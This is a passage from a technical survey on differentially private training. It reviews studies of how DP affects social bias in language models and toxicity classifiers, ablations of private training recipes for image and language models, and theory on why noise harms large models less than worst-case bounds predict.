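$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal P}\bigl|t(s^{(1)}(p))-t(s^{(2)}(p))\bigr| .$$

This bias score can rise even when a model treats both genders equally. Suppose every completion is either toxic (1) or harmless (0), and the probability of toxicity is 2% for both genders. About 4% of pairs will differ by chance, which gives a bias of 0.04. If the probability rises to 10% for both genders, the bias rises to 0.18. The private models were more toxic overall, so they would score worse on this measure even if they treated men and women alike.

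Two of the other measures avoid this problem by directly comparing the model's next-word probabilities for the male and female prompts. Both measures also rose, which is better evidence that DP changed how the model treats gender.

The private models were also worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of about 30 to 35 compared with 20 for the standard model. Srivastava and colleagues used the same learning rate and a batch size of 16 for every model. Such small batches usually hurt DP-SGD, so better settings might have reduced both the loss of quality and the added bias.

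### Adding copies with the gender swapped

Srivastava and colleagues attribute the increase in bias to clipping, which removes more of the signal from text with larger gradients. In their experiments, text with many female words had larger gradients than text with many male words, and DP widened the difference. In one run at $\varepsilon=50$, however, DP widened it only from 1.2% to 1.9%, while toxicity bias rose from 0.027 to 0.098. Such a small change in gradients probably does not explain such a large change in bias.

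Their remedy is counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a copy of a training text with the gendered words swapped. If the data contain "A man works as a doctor", the model also trains on "A woman works as a doctor". They used a list of 248 words and varied the share of texts they augmented from none to all.

In the run at $\varepsilon=50$, the copies lowered toxicity bias from 0.098 to 0.065, removing a little under half of the increase over the standard model. In the main experiments, the bias added by DP tended to shrink as the share of copied texts rose. Its correlation with that share was −0.97 for the balance of male and female words in the output, −0.73 for occupations, −0.71 for toxicity and −0.28 for sentiment. Because each correlation is based on five shares, only the first is statistically significant at the 5% level.

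A text and its word-swapped copy both come from the same person, so a developer who computes $\varepsilon$ for single training examples will understate what the model can reveal about that person's record. Word swapping is also harder to use for race or religion, where a simple swap often produces nonsense.

### A study that found no added bias

Matzken and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about DP. They fine-tuned GPT-2-Medium with LoRA on 3.6 million sentences from unpublished authors' books. One of their tests, BEC-Pro, compares pairs of sentences such as "This man is a carpenter" and "This woman is a carpenter". Its score is the percentage of pairs in which the male version is more likely.

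| Model | StereoSet | BEC-Pro | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained only | 66.2 | 43.7 | – |
| Standard | 66.5 | 59.1 | 17.8 |
| Private | 66.2 | 43.6 | 91.2 |

Matzken and colleagues conclude that DP has a negligible effect on bias in language modelling. But the private model's bias scores are almost identical to the pre-trained model's, and its perplexity is five times the standard model's. It probably learned very little, so it had little chance to become more biased. The researchers trained only 393,000 weights and suggest that DP might have a larger effect if applied to every layer.

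In both studies, private fine-tuning left stereotype scores closer to the pre-trained model's than standard fine-tuning did. The studies reached different conclusions because standard fine-tuning had different effects. In one, standard fine-tuning on Wikipedia text lowered the stereotype score, so the private model looked worse by comparison. In the other, standard fine-tuning on books moved the model further from neutral on BEC-Pro, so the private model looked slightly better.

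### Classifiers for toxic comments

In *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?*, Islam, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the detection of abusive comments, where a biased model might flag harmless remarks because they mention a certain group. They fine-tuned the last three layers of BERT at five values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.5 to 9, and averaged three runs of each model. Their data were online comments from Jigsaw, rated for toxicity, and social media posts that researchers at UC Berkeley rated for hate speech.

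At $\varepsilon=9$, DP lowered overall AUC by 2.6 points on Jigsaw and by 4.2 points on the Berkeley data. The table shows the losses at $\varepsilon=0.5$, the strongest privacy guarantee, for comments that mention each group.

| Group mentioned | Jigsaw, training comments | Jigsaw, AUC loss | Berkeley, training comments | Berkeley, AUC loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 216,501 | 7.4 | 26,994 | 6.5 |
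| Men | 6,562 | 9.7 | 3,157 | 8.1 |
| Women | 7,589 | 7.9 | 7,157 | 6.7 |
| Transgender people | 445 | 0.8 | 1,126 | 3.3 |
| White people | 5,119 | 6.3 | 2,337 | 5.7 |
| Black people | 3,270 | 8.1 | 3,671 | 3.6 |
| Asian people | 640 | 1.6 | 1,038 | 6.9 |

Islam and colleagues count every loss of AUC within a group as an increase in bias. Berrada and colleagues, in their work on X-rays, counted a disparity only when a group lost more than the population as a whole. By that definition, disparity rose for three of the six groups in each dataset and fell for the other three. The smallest groups in Jigsaw lost the least, although these results are very uncertain. The test set has only 26 toxic comments that mention transgender people and 21 that mention Asian people, so an AUC for either group has a standard error of about five points.

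Two further measures compare comments across groups. BPSN is the probability that a toxic comment about other subjects scores higher than a harmless comment mentioning the group. When it falls, harmless comments about the group become more likely to look toxic. On Jigsaw, BPSN fell by 9.8 points for comments mentioning Black people and by 3.6 points for those mentioning Asian people, compared with an overall loss of 7.4 points. BNSP compares toxic comments about the group with harmless ones about other subjects. It fell most for comments mentioning men, by about 11 points in both datasets. These results are stronger evidence of unequal harm than the AUC within each group.

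By contrast, equalized odds, which is based on the classifier's final yes-or-no decisions, generally improved under strong privacy. It improved only because the classifier got worse at finding abuse in most groups, which brought their detection rates closer together. On the Berkeley data, the share of hateful posts it caught fell from 62% without DP to 37% at $\varepsilon=0.5$.

Demographic parity worsened on Jigsaw and improved on the Berkeley data. The private model flagged more harmless comments than the standard model on Jigsaw (11.1% versus 8.0%) and fewer on the Berkeley data (6.9% versus 12.0%), and the rates at which groups' comments are flagged can differ less when a model flags fewer comments overall. Islam and colleagues trained every model with a batch size of 64 and the same learning rate, so a private model with better settings might have lost less on all these measures.

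### A model with private pre-training

DP can also cover pre-training, as in VaultGemma, the Google model whose factual accuracy Ramesh and colleagues tested. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that the model was trained on the same mixture of data as the Gemma 2 models, but that it is still less capable than models trained without DP.

*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) compared VaultGemma ($\varepsilon=2$) with two standard Google models on all four kinds of test. Gemma-3-1B is about the same size as VaultGemma but from a newer family, while Gemma-2-2B is from the same family but twice as large. None of the three had been trained to follow instructions.

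The clearest differences were in sentence scoring. Besides StereoSet, Tenorio and colleagues used CrowS-Pairs, which covers nine kinds of bias, and WinoBias, whose sentence pairs differ only in a gendered pronoun. Identifying whom the pronoun refers to requires world knowledge in WinoBias type 1, but only grammar in type 2. The table shows stereotype scores, where 50 is neutral.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
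|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, fill in a word | 62.6 | 64.4 | 66.6 |
| StereoSet, choose the next sentence | 52.0 | 54.1 | 57.6 |
| WinoBias type 1 | 50.3 | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| WinoBias type 2 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 58.0 | 63.0 | 64.3 |

Of the three models, VaultGemma was closest to neutral on every benchmark except WinoBias type 2. Tenorio and colleagues suggest that DP weakens memorised links between groups and stereotypes, and that these links matter less where grammar determines the answer. But type 2 pairs also differ only in the pronoun, and all three models gave the stereotyped version a higher probability about 62% of the time, so DP apparently did not reduce that preference. The effect also varies between kinds of bias. On CrowS-Pairs, VaultGemma was closer to neutral than Gemma-3-1B on race (55.4 against 61.9), no different on nationality and further from neutral on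 disability (64.4 against 61.0).

Results for completions were mixed. Tenorio and colleagues used prompts from BOLD, which draws on Wikipedia, and HolisticBias, which uses sentence templates. For regard and sentiment, they averaged the gaps between groups in the shares of positive, neutral and negative completions. The table shows these averages in percentage points, along with gaps in the share of toxic completions. It leaves out toxicity on BOLD, where every model's rate was below 0.5%.

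| Measure and prompts | Groups | VaultGemma | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regard, BOLD | Gender | 0.75 | 5.36 | 3.98 |
| Regard, BOLD | Race | 1.01 | 1.80 | 2.34 |
| Regard, HolisticBias | Gender | 2.35 | 0.90 | 1.96 |
| Regard, HolisticBias | Race | 3.37 | 4.28 | 4.95 |
| Sentiment, BOLD | Gender | 2.60 | 6.46 | 2.25 |
| Sentiment, BOLD | Race | 3.09 | 2.80 | 3.81 |
| Sentiment, HolisticBias | Gender | 2.15 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
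| Sentiment, HolisticBias | Race | 1.73 | 1.68 | 2.12 |
| Toxicity, HolisticBias | Gender | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Toxicity, HolisticBias | Race | 0.79 | 2.10 | 2.05 |

VaultGemma has the smallest gap on three of the four regard tests but on none of the sentiment tests. Many of these differences may be due to chance. Each benchmark has 6,020 prompts. If they are split about evenly among the four groups, the gap between two groups has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points when their shares are near 30%.

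The other tests were mostly too hard for the models. Tenorio and colleagues tested tabular classification by turning records into text and giving the model up to eight solved examples. On the Adult income data, with four examples balanced by race and income, VaultGemma had a demographic parity gap of 0.03, compared with 0.08 for Gemma-3-1B and 0.07 for Gemma-2-2B. But its accuracy was only 54.3%, where guessing would give 50%, compared with 66.3% for Gemma-3-1B and 64.7% for Gemma-2-2B. On the German Credit data with eight examples, VaultGemma's fairness gaps were zero, normally a perfect score, but its accuracy was also 0%, presumably because it gave no usable answers.

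The questions came from BBQ, a benchmark with three possible answers to each question. When the text contained the answer, VaultGemma was right on 31% to 36% of questions, depending on the topic, which is no better than guessing. Its stereotype scores on the ambiguous questions, where the text doesn't contain the answer, were between 49 and 51.5, but they are weak evidence about bias because the model may have been guessing there too. Gemma-2-2B did somewhat better than chance, with 45% to 50% correct, and its stereotype scores were between 46 and 52.

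### Why a weaker model can look less biased

Sentence scoring has the same weakness in a less obvious form. A model that scored sentences at random would have a perfectly neutral stereotype score of 50. StereoSet's developers tried to correct for this with a combined score,

$$\text{ICAT}=\text{LMS}\times\frac{\min(\text{SS},\,100-\text{SS})}{50},$$

where LMS is the language modelling score and SS the stereotype score. The correction is weak. A random model would rank one of the two meaningful sentences above the nonsense in two thirds of cases, for an ICAT of 66.7. On the fill-in-a-word test, VaultGemma scored 72.5, Gemma-3-1B 69.3 and Gemma-2-2B 65.0, so the largest model did worse than random scoring would.

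On both parts of StereoSet, the models rank in the same order for language skill as for stereotyping, with VaultGemma lowest and Gemma-2-2B highest. The gap between the two standard models is larger than the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma-3-1B. General ability could therefore explain the StereoSet results without any separate effect of DP, although VaultGemma's larger leads on CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias type 1 are harder to explain this way.

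Arnold, Gröbner and Schreiner (2024), in *Characterizing Stereotypical Bias from Privacy-preserving Pre-Training*, note that earlier studies had linked greater language skill to more stereotyping. They trained BERT on texts altered with a word-level form of DP, which differs from DP-SGD. Stereotyping generally fell as privacy became stronger, but not evenly across social domains, so lower language skill does not reduce every bias equally.

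To isolate the effect of private pre-training, researchers would need to compare VaultGemma with a standard model of the same size, design and training data. Even that comparison would not settle how private fine-tuning affects bias, because a model being fine-tuned has already learned stereotypes from public text before DP begins.

### Larger fine-tuned models

The largest privately fine-tuned model with a published bias test appears to be GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights. Srivastava and colleagues briefly checked their race and religion results on it and found the same trend. Tenorio and colleagues leave fine-tuned private models to future work. *Investigating Social Bias Propagation in Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* covers newer models, including LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma, but it studies how biased data spreads when many participants train a shared model without pooling their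 data, which is a different approach to privacy. *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) proposes a faster way to train private models and advises developers to check fairness themselves before using one.

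## Experiments that change one ingredient at a time

In an ablation, researchers change one part of a method, keep the rest the same and measure the effect. Ablations are useful here because the best private models differ from earlier ones in many ways. For example, when De and colleagues raised the best private fine-tuning result on ImageNet from 47.8% to 86.7%, they used a different network, a far larger public dataset and longer training. It is hard to tell from the total gain how much each change contributed.

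Most of these experiments change the ingredient only in the private model. A change that adds five points to the private model's accuracy narrows the gap only if it adds fewer than five to the standard model's, and many papers don't test the change on both.

### Better features or more data

In *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, Tramèr and Boneh (2020) passed images through a scattering network, a fixed series of filters that learns nothing from data, and trained a linear classifier on the output with DP-SGD. On CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=3$, this classifier reached 67.0% accuracy, while the best private network trained from raw pixels reached 59.2%. Without DP, networks trained from pixels do better, because the linear classifier's accuracy does not rise much above 71%.

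On MNIST, the linear classifier was more accurate than the pixel network even though it had more weights (40,000 versus 26,000), so its advantage there can't be explained by having fewer weights and therefore receiving less noise. On CIFAR-10, shrinking the pixel network to about the size of the linear classifier made little difference.

Tramèr and Boneh found a better explanation by training each model at a high and a low learning rate, with and without noise. At the high rate, every model learned quickly without noise and did very badly with it. At the low rate, about a tenth as large, noise hardly affected training. DP therefore forces a model to take small steps, and the privacy budget limits how many it can take. The scattering features did well because a classifier could learn from them in a few small steps, while the pixel network was still improving slowly when the budget ran out.

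More private data also helps, since it allows more steps at the same $\varepsilon$. Tramèr and Boneh added up to 500,000 similar images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 and found that the network trained on pixels needed about ten times the original data to outperform the scattering features, an increase that a hospital can rarely achieve with patient data.

Features learned from public images gave even higher accuracy. A linear probe on a network pre-trained on CIFAR-100 reached 80.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=2$, four points below the same probe without DP. With a network pre-trained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs, the private probe reached 92.7% and the gap shrank to about two points.

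Mehta, Krichene and colleagues tested the effect of public data more cleanly. They took features from two vision transformers of the same design, one pre-trained on ImageNet and the other on ImageNet-21K, which has about eleven times as many images. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 with ten steps of their covariance method.

| Privacy | ImageNet features | ImageNet-21K features | Gain |
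|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 53.7 | 78.5 | 24.8 |
| $\varepsilon=1$ | 64.9 | 82.7 | 17.8 |
| $\varepsilon=8$ | 70.4 | 83.9 | 13.5 |
| No DP | 71.4 | 84.3 | 12.9 |

This comparison includes the standard model, so it measures the gap between private and standard fine-tuning directly. The gap fell from 6.5 points to 1.6 at $\varepsilon=1$ and from 1.0 to 0.4 at $\varepsilon=8$. Better features improved both private and standard models, with the largest gain where privacy was strongest. Replacing the ImageNet model with a much larger transformer pre-trained on JFT showed the same pattern, adding 23.2 points at $\varepsilon=1$ and 19.7 at $\varepsilon=8$, although that comparison changes both the network and the data. On CIFAR-10, where there was less room to improve, switching to ImageNet-21K added 5.9 points at $\varepsilon=1$ and 5.4 at $\varepsilon=8$.

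De and colleagues' ImageNet experiments help separate the effect of the network from that of the pre-training data. With linear probes at $\varepsilon=8$ and the same public data, going from a 50-layer network to a 200-layer one raised accuracy from 75.4% to 79.9%. Larger batches and longer training raised the deeper network's accuracy to 81.3%. Replacing its 300 million public images with 4 billion added only about another point, to 82.2%, while a stronger network design pre-trained on the same 4 billion images reached 86.7%. The extra data may have had little effect because the network passed over the smaller collection ten times and the larger one once. It processed 3 billion images in one case and 4 billion in the other, so the two runs differed mostly in the variety of images.

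A developer can also choose which public data to use. *Selective Pre-training for Private Fine-tuning*, by Yu, Gopi and colleagues (2023), proposes pre-training small language models on the part of a public collection that most resembles the private data. Because the selection depends on the private records, it needs its own share of the privacy budget, and the researchers use DP to train the classifier that selects the text. They found that careful selection matters a great deal for small models. This qualifies the finding by Mehta, Krichene and colleagues that off-the-shelf features can be good enough. Their evidence came from large image networks, which have the capacity to learn a wide range of features.

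More recent work still treats features as the main bottleneck. *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (2025) cites newer findings that learning features from synthetic data and preprocessing features both help private training, and concludes that improving feature quality is essential.

### The recipe for image models

With the pre-trained network fixed, Berrada and colleagues name four things that make private training more accurate, in order of importance:

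1. good signal propagation without batch normalisation;
2. much larger batches than in standard training;
3. a carefully tuned noise multiplier;
4. averaging the weights over the course of training.

The ranking comes without numbers. The closest ones are from an earlier ablation in which De and colleagues trained a 40-layer network from scratch on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=8$. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it, and each accuracy is the median of five runs, measured on validation images.

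| Change | Accuracy (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Network with batch normalisation removed | 50.8 | – |
| Group normalisation added | 66.3 | 15.5 |
| Batch size raised from 256 to 4,096 | 70.0 | 3.7 |
| Weight standardisation | 71.2 | 1.2 |
| 16 augmented copies of each image | 78.4 | 7.2 |
| Weight averaging | 79.7 | 1.3 |

The gains depend on the order of the rows, because a change may help more or less once others are in place. They were also measured in training without public data. A pre-trained network starts with working features, so improving signal propagation in particular could add less than 15.5 points in fine-tuning.

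**Normalisation.** In a deep network, signals can fade or blow up as they pass from layer to layer, and training then stalls. Batch normalisation prevents this by rescaling each signal $a_i$ with the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ of that signal over the whole batch:

$$\hat a_i=\frac{a_i-m}{s}.$$

The privacy proof for DP-SGD assumes that each example affects only its own gradient, so adding or removing one example changes the sum of the clipped gradients by at most the clipping norm $C$. Batch normalisation breaks this assumption because every example affects the batch statistics $m$ and $s$, and through them every other example's gradient. Clipping still limits the length of each gradient to $C$, but adding or removing one example can now change all the other gradients, each by up to $2C$. In a batch of 4,096, the sum could in the worst case change by more than 8,000 times $C$, and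 noise scaled to $C$ would not hide a change that large.

Group normalisation avoids the problem by computing the mean and standard deviation over groups of the network's internal signals for a single image. Weight standardisation rescales the network's weights, which involves no training examples.

**Large batches.** The noise in each coordinate of the average gradient has standard deviation $\sigma C/B$, so a larger batch size $B$ dilutes it. But larger batches also include each example more often, which costs privacy and forces the noise multiplier $\sigma$ up. The formula for $\mu$ that Bu and colleagues derived gives a rough idea of the balance. Take 45,000 training images, 2,500 steps and $\mu=1.57$, the value for an image classifier at $\varepsilon=8$:

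| Batch size | Noise multiplier needed | Noise in the average, as a share of $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.54 | 0.0021 |
| 4,096 | 3.0 | 0.00073 |
| 16,384 | 11.6 | 0.00071 |

Increasing the batch size from 256 to 4,096 removes about two thirds of the noise, and increasing it further removes almost none. De and colleagues still found small improvements up to 16,384, perhaps because a larger batch also represents the dataset better. Computation keeps rising with batch size, and 2,500 steps at 16,384 process 64 times as many images as at 256. De and colleagues advise developers with limited computing power to settle for a moderate batch, about 2,048 for this network and dataset.

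**The noise multiplier.** At a fixed $\varepsilon$ and batch size, adding more noise per step allows more training steps. De and colleagues tried a range of noise multipliers with batches of 4,096, tuning the learning rate again for each. Accuracy on both the training images and new ones peaked at a noise multiplier of about 3.0, which allows about 2,500 steps, and fell at higher values. In standard training, by contrast, more steps almost always improve the fit to the training data. They also found that the best number of steps grows roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon$, and used this rule to avoid a new search at every privacy level.

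Berrada and colleagues found that, for fine-tuning, a value near 2 usually gave good accuracy with a reasonable amount of compute. The clipping norm hardly affected accuracy as long as it wasn't too large, but it greatly affected adversarial robustness in Bu and Zhang's experiments.

**Weight averaging.** Noisy steps make the weights jitter around a good solution, and averaging smooths this out. The usual form is a running average,

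$$\bar w_t=\beta\,\bar w_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,w_t,$$

where $\beta$ is slightly below 1. It costs no privacy, because the guarantee for DP-SGD already covers every intermediate version of the weights. Standard models can use it too, and on the X-rays Berrada and colleagues combined predictions from ten stages of training for both kinds of model, so that part of their procedure did not favour DP.

**Augmented copies.** Standard training usually shows the network a randomly cropped or flipped version of each image. In private training, De and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy, probably because it makes the gradients more variable when the model can afford only a limited number of steps. What helped was to make $K$ altered copies of an image, average their gradients, and clip the average:

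$$\text{clip}_C\!\left(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_{i,k}\right).$$

As in Wu and colleagues' robustness training, the extra copies cost computing time but no privacy, because clipping comes after the averaging.

Augmentation produced the second-largest gain in the ablation, 7.2 points, but it isn't among the four main elements. Berrada and colleagues left it out of their main fine-tuning runs because of the computation it requires. Their private models might have been somewhat better with it, but we don't know how much of the 7.2-point gain would carry over to fine-tuning.

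### Batch size, learning rate and optimiser

A larger batch helps only if the learning rate suits it. *Three Tools for Practical Differential Privacy* (2018) demonstrated this with small networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=20$. Raising the batch size from 128 to 1,024 and the learning rate by the same factor increased accuracy from 61.6% to 66.9%. Raising only the batch size lowered accuracy to 47.2%.

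Li and colleagues found much the same when fine-tuning GPT-2 to describe restaurants at $\varepsilon=3$. They varied batch size and learning rate together, across many combinations, while keeping the number of passes over the data fixed. The best models, with BLEU scores of about 62, used large batches and high learning rates. Small batches and low learning rates, the usual choice for fine-tuning a language model without DP, did considerably worse. This probably explains part of the early pessimism about private language models, since developers who added DP but kept their usual settings would have started with a poor combination.

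When Li and colleagues fixed the number of steps instead, larger batches were almost always better. They also found that the ratio of the average clipped gradient's length to the noise's length over the first 30 steps predicted the finished model's quality well. A developer could use this ratio to reject bad settings early, although computing it on private data also uses some of the privacy budget.

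Researchers disagree somewhat about how much batch size matters. Tramèr and Boneh argue that DP-SGD performs about equally well over a range of batch sizes if the learning rate rises in proportion, so a developer can fix the batch size and tune only the learning rate. Li and colleagues found that this rule failed for GPT-2, where small batches with low learning rates did not match large batches with high ones. The calculation for CIFAR-10 suggests this is because the noise multiplier can't fall far enough with small batches to offset averaging over fewer examples, so the noise grows faster than the rule assumes. The rule also has a limit for large batches, where De and colleagues found that the best learning rate stopped rising.

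Very large batches leave time for only a few training steps, and simple optimisers use those steps poorly. Mehta, Kurakin and colleagues fitted a linear probe on a wide 50-layer network at $\varepsilon=10$ and got 47.1% on ImageNet with the common momentum method. Changing only the optimiser to LAMB, which adjusts the step in each layer to the size of that layer's weights, raised this to 68.8%. Some of that 22-point gain probably offsets the harm from large batches, because the standard, non-private probe trained with momentum also dropped, from 74.1% with batches of about 131,000 to 61.9% with batches of about half a million. The team also found it crucial to start the new last layer with weights at or near zero.

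Training for more steps can raise accuracy without DP but lower it with DP. Mehta, Krichene and colleagues trained a linear probe for CIFAR-100 on JFT features with the Adam optimiser, using the whole dataset as one batch. Without DP, accuracy rose from 83.5% after one step to 88.2% after ten and 90.0% after a hundred. At $\varepsilon=1$, it rose from 82.1% to 83.9% and then fell to 78.7%, because the same privacy budget was split across a hundred steps. Their covariance method reached 88.1% in ten steps at $\varepsilon=1$. This supports Tramèr and Boneh's view that private training works best with whatever learns fastest.

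Adding DP can even change which error measure works best. On ImageNet without DP, logistic regression fitted with Newton's method reached 88.9% accuracy and least squares reached 87.5%. At $\varepsilon=1$, least squares did better, with 86.2% against 83.6%. Newton's method needs a separate noisy curvature matrix for every class, while least squares can share part of the curvature information between classes. The more recent *PRISM* likewise found that the best optimiser for LoRA changed when DP was added, so a developer can't safely pick a method by testing it without noise.

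### Matching the task to the pre-training

Li and colleagues also tested how much it helps to turn a classification task into the kind of fill-in-the-blank exercise used to pretrain RoBERTa. The table gives the change in accuracy at $\varepsilon=8$, in percentage points, compared with adding a new output layer.

| Task | Training examples | RoBERTa-Base | RoBERTa-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | over 60,000 | +6.2 | +2.9 |
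| QNLI | over 100,000 | +3.1 | +1.7 |
| MNLI | under 400,000 | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| QQP | under 400,000 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

The six-point gain comes from the smallest dataset and the smaller model. On the two largest datasets, the rewording barely helped the smaller model. One plausible explanation is that a new output layer is hard to learn from noisy gradients when examples are scarce, but easy when there are several hundred thousand. However, the four tasks differ in other ways, and film reviews may suit the format better. The comparison also lacks a standard model with the same rewording, so it isn't clear how much of the gain would narrow the gap between private and standard fine-tuning.

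### Which layers to train

Training more layers lets a network adapt further but adds noise to more weights. Most studies compare only the extremes, training a linear probe and training the whole network. Cattan, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning with Differential Privacy Necessitates an Additional Hyperparameter Search*, tried training just the first and last layers. They reused De and colleagues' network, pre-trained on ImageNet, and left every other setting unchanged. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-100.

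| Layers trained | $\varepsilon=1$ | $\varepsilon=2$ | $\varepsilon=4$ | $\varepsilon=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 70.3 | 73.9 | 76.1 | 77.6 |
| All | 67.4 | 74.7 | 79.2 | 81.8 |
| First and last | 73.7 | 77.9 | 81.0 | 82.1 |

The 67.4% figure comes from De and colleagues' detailed results. Cattan and colleagues list 70.3% for the whole network at $\varepsilon=1$, the same as for the last layer. They may have copied it from De and colleagues' summary, which gives the best result at each privacy level regardless of method. The gain over the best alternative is 3.4 points either way.

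At $\varepsilon=2$, training the two layers together reached 77.9%, 3.2 points more than training the whole network, but at $\varepsilon=8$ the advantage was only 0.3 points. On CIFAR-10, where every method was already above 93%, the largest gain was 0.3 points, and at $\varepsilon=8$ training the whole network was slightly better. So training only these two layers helps most when noise is the main obstacle. Cattan and colleagues suggest that the last layer holds what is specific to the task and the first layer holds the most general features, but they did not test other pairs of layers or report a standard model trained the same way.

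Berrada and colleagues found that whether to train every layer or only the last one depends on the dataset. On ImageNet, the two gave comparable results. On Places-365 and both X-ray datasets, training every layer was significantly better. They suggest this is because ImageNet resembles the JFT pre-training images more closely than the other datasets do. The explanation fits the few-shot results of Tobaben and colleagues, whose private models performed worst on tasks far from the pre-training data. It is still a guess based on four datasets, which also differ in size and in the kind of label.

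Batch size may also matter. When Mehta, Kurakin and colleagues used very large batches, training only the last layer worked better than training the whole network, even without DP. They attribute this to the difficulty of optimising a deep network in so few steps. A linear probe can therefore outperform full fine-tuning under DP for reasons that have little to do with noise.

Choosing the wrong weights to train can badly hurt a language model's performance. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned only the top two blocks of GPT-2 on the restaurant data at $\varepsilon=8$, the BLEU score was 26.9, hardly better than the 24.2 they got by training from scratch. Fine-tuning all the weights gave 63.2, and LoRA, which trains far fewer weights but spreads them through the network, gave 63.4.

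Sha and colleagues' 2026 results confirm that training only some layers can be worthwhile, provided the method for choosing them accounts for the noise. Cattan and colleagues acknowledge that searching over layers on the private data also leaks information. This is a reason to search on artificial examples, as Sha and colleagues did.

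## Theory on when noise does little harm to large models

Tramèr and Boneh's experiments suggest that private models must learn in a few small steps. They don't explain how a model can learn when training adds noise to each of its several hundred million weights. For years, the best-known theory predicted that such a model would learn poorly.

### The worst-case bound

That prediction goes back to Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*. They considered a model with $p$ weights $\theta$, trained on $n$ records $d_i$ by minimising

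$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;d_i).$$

They assumed that each record's loss $\ell$ is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), that its gradient is never longer than 1, and that the weights stay in a convex region of diameter 1. Under these assumptions, every private algorithm has some dataset on which its average loss per record exceeds the lowest possible by at least about

$$\min\!\left(1,\frac{\sqrt p}{\varepsilon n}\right).$$

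They also gave a noisy gradient method that reaches this rate, apart from logarithmic factors, so nobody can improve on it without further assumptions. With the small positive $\delta$ used in DP-SGD, the bound grows with the square root of the number of weights. Going from 3 million weights to 947 million therefore multiplies it by about 18, and offsetting that would take about 18 times as many records. Berrada and colleagues describe the bound as linear in the number of weights, which is true only when $\delta=0$.

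A simple example of a hard case is a dataset where each record lists $p$ unrelated yes-or-no attributes and the best weights reveal the average of every attribute. Because the attributes are unrelated, the algorithm has to protect $p$ separate averages with one privacy budget. The theorem never showed that private fine-tuning would fail, because training a deep network is not a convex problem and photographs are not lists of unrelated attributes. Still, according to Berrada and colleagues, the theorem is part of why researchers concentrated on small models.

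### How long the noise is

When each example's gradient is clipped to length 1, the noise multiplier is $\sigma$ and the batch size is $B$, the noise in the average gradient has a standard deviation of $\sigma/B$ per weight and a total length of about $\sigma\sqrt p/B$ over all $p$ weights. The average gradient can't be longer than 1, and it is usually much shorter because the examples' gradients partly cancel.

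The table shows this formula's results for two of Berrada and colleagues' runs at $\varepsilon=8$ and for a hypothetical run that trains the whole network with their ImageNet settings.

| Run | Trained weights | Noise per weight | Length of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, last layer | 3 million | 0.0000167 | 0.03 |
| ImageNet, all layers (hypothetical) | 947 million | 0.0000167 | 0.51 |
| CheXpert, all layers | 72 million | 0.00022 | 1.9 |

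Training only the last layer makes the noise about 18 times shorter, and the large batch of 262,144 photographs shortens it even more. With the same noise multiplier and a batch of 4,096, the ImageNet noise lengths would be 1.9 for the last layer and 33 for the whole model, although a smaller batch would also need a smaller multiplier for the same $\varepsilon$.

The CheXpert row is puzzling because the private model came within 0.73 points of the standard one, even though the noise at every step was nearly twice as long as the average gradient could be. One reason is that noise from different steps partly cancels. Over 3,000 steps, the accumulated noise grows by a factor of about 55, while a steady signal grows by a factor of 3,000.

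Along any single direction, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.00022, however many weights the model has. Nearly all of the noise's length comes from being spread over 72 million directions. If the loss hardly changes along most of them, most of the noise does little harm. The theories that predict better results than the worst case give different reasons why the loss might behave this way in fine-tuning.

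### Gradients that lie in few directions

Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, asked how much of the gradient is left after removing its components in the $k$ most important directions. If $P_k$ is the projection onto those directions and $F$ is the average loss, they assume that

$$\lVert (I-P_k)\nabla F(\theta)\rVert\le G_k$$

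for all weights $\theta$. If $G_k$ falls at least as fast as $G_0k^{-c}$ for some $c$ above ½, then DP-SGD's excess training loss is at most of the order of

$$G_0D\left(\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon n}\right)^{2c/(1+2c)},$$

where $D$ is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. The number of weights has dropped out.

For any choice of $k$, the proof gives a bound proportional to

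$$\frac{\sqrt{k\log(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon n}+\frac{1}{k^{c}} .$$

The square-root term is the error from noise in $k$ directions, and $1/k^c$ is the error from the remaining directions. The $k$ that best balances these terms depends on the privacy level and the amount of data, but not on $p$. On new data, the bound also includes a sampling error of order $1/\sqrt n$, which standard training has too. At a fixed $\varepsilon$, the privacy term shrinks faster than the sampling error, so with enough data it becomes the smaller part of the error.

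The theorem assumes a convex loss, so it applies most directly to a linear probe. It also requires at least about $n^2$ steps, each on one example, which is 3.6 billion steps for the 60,000 film reviews in SST-2. Li and colleagues needed only about 200 updates in practice.

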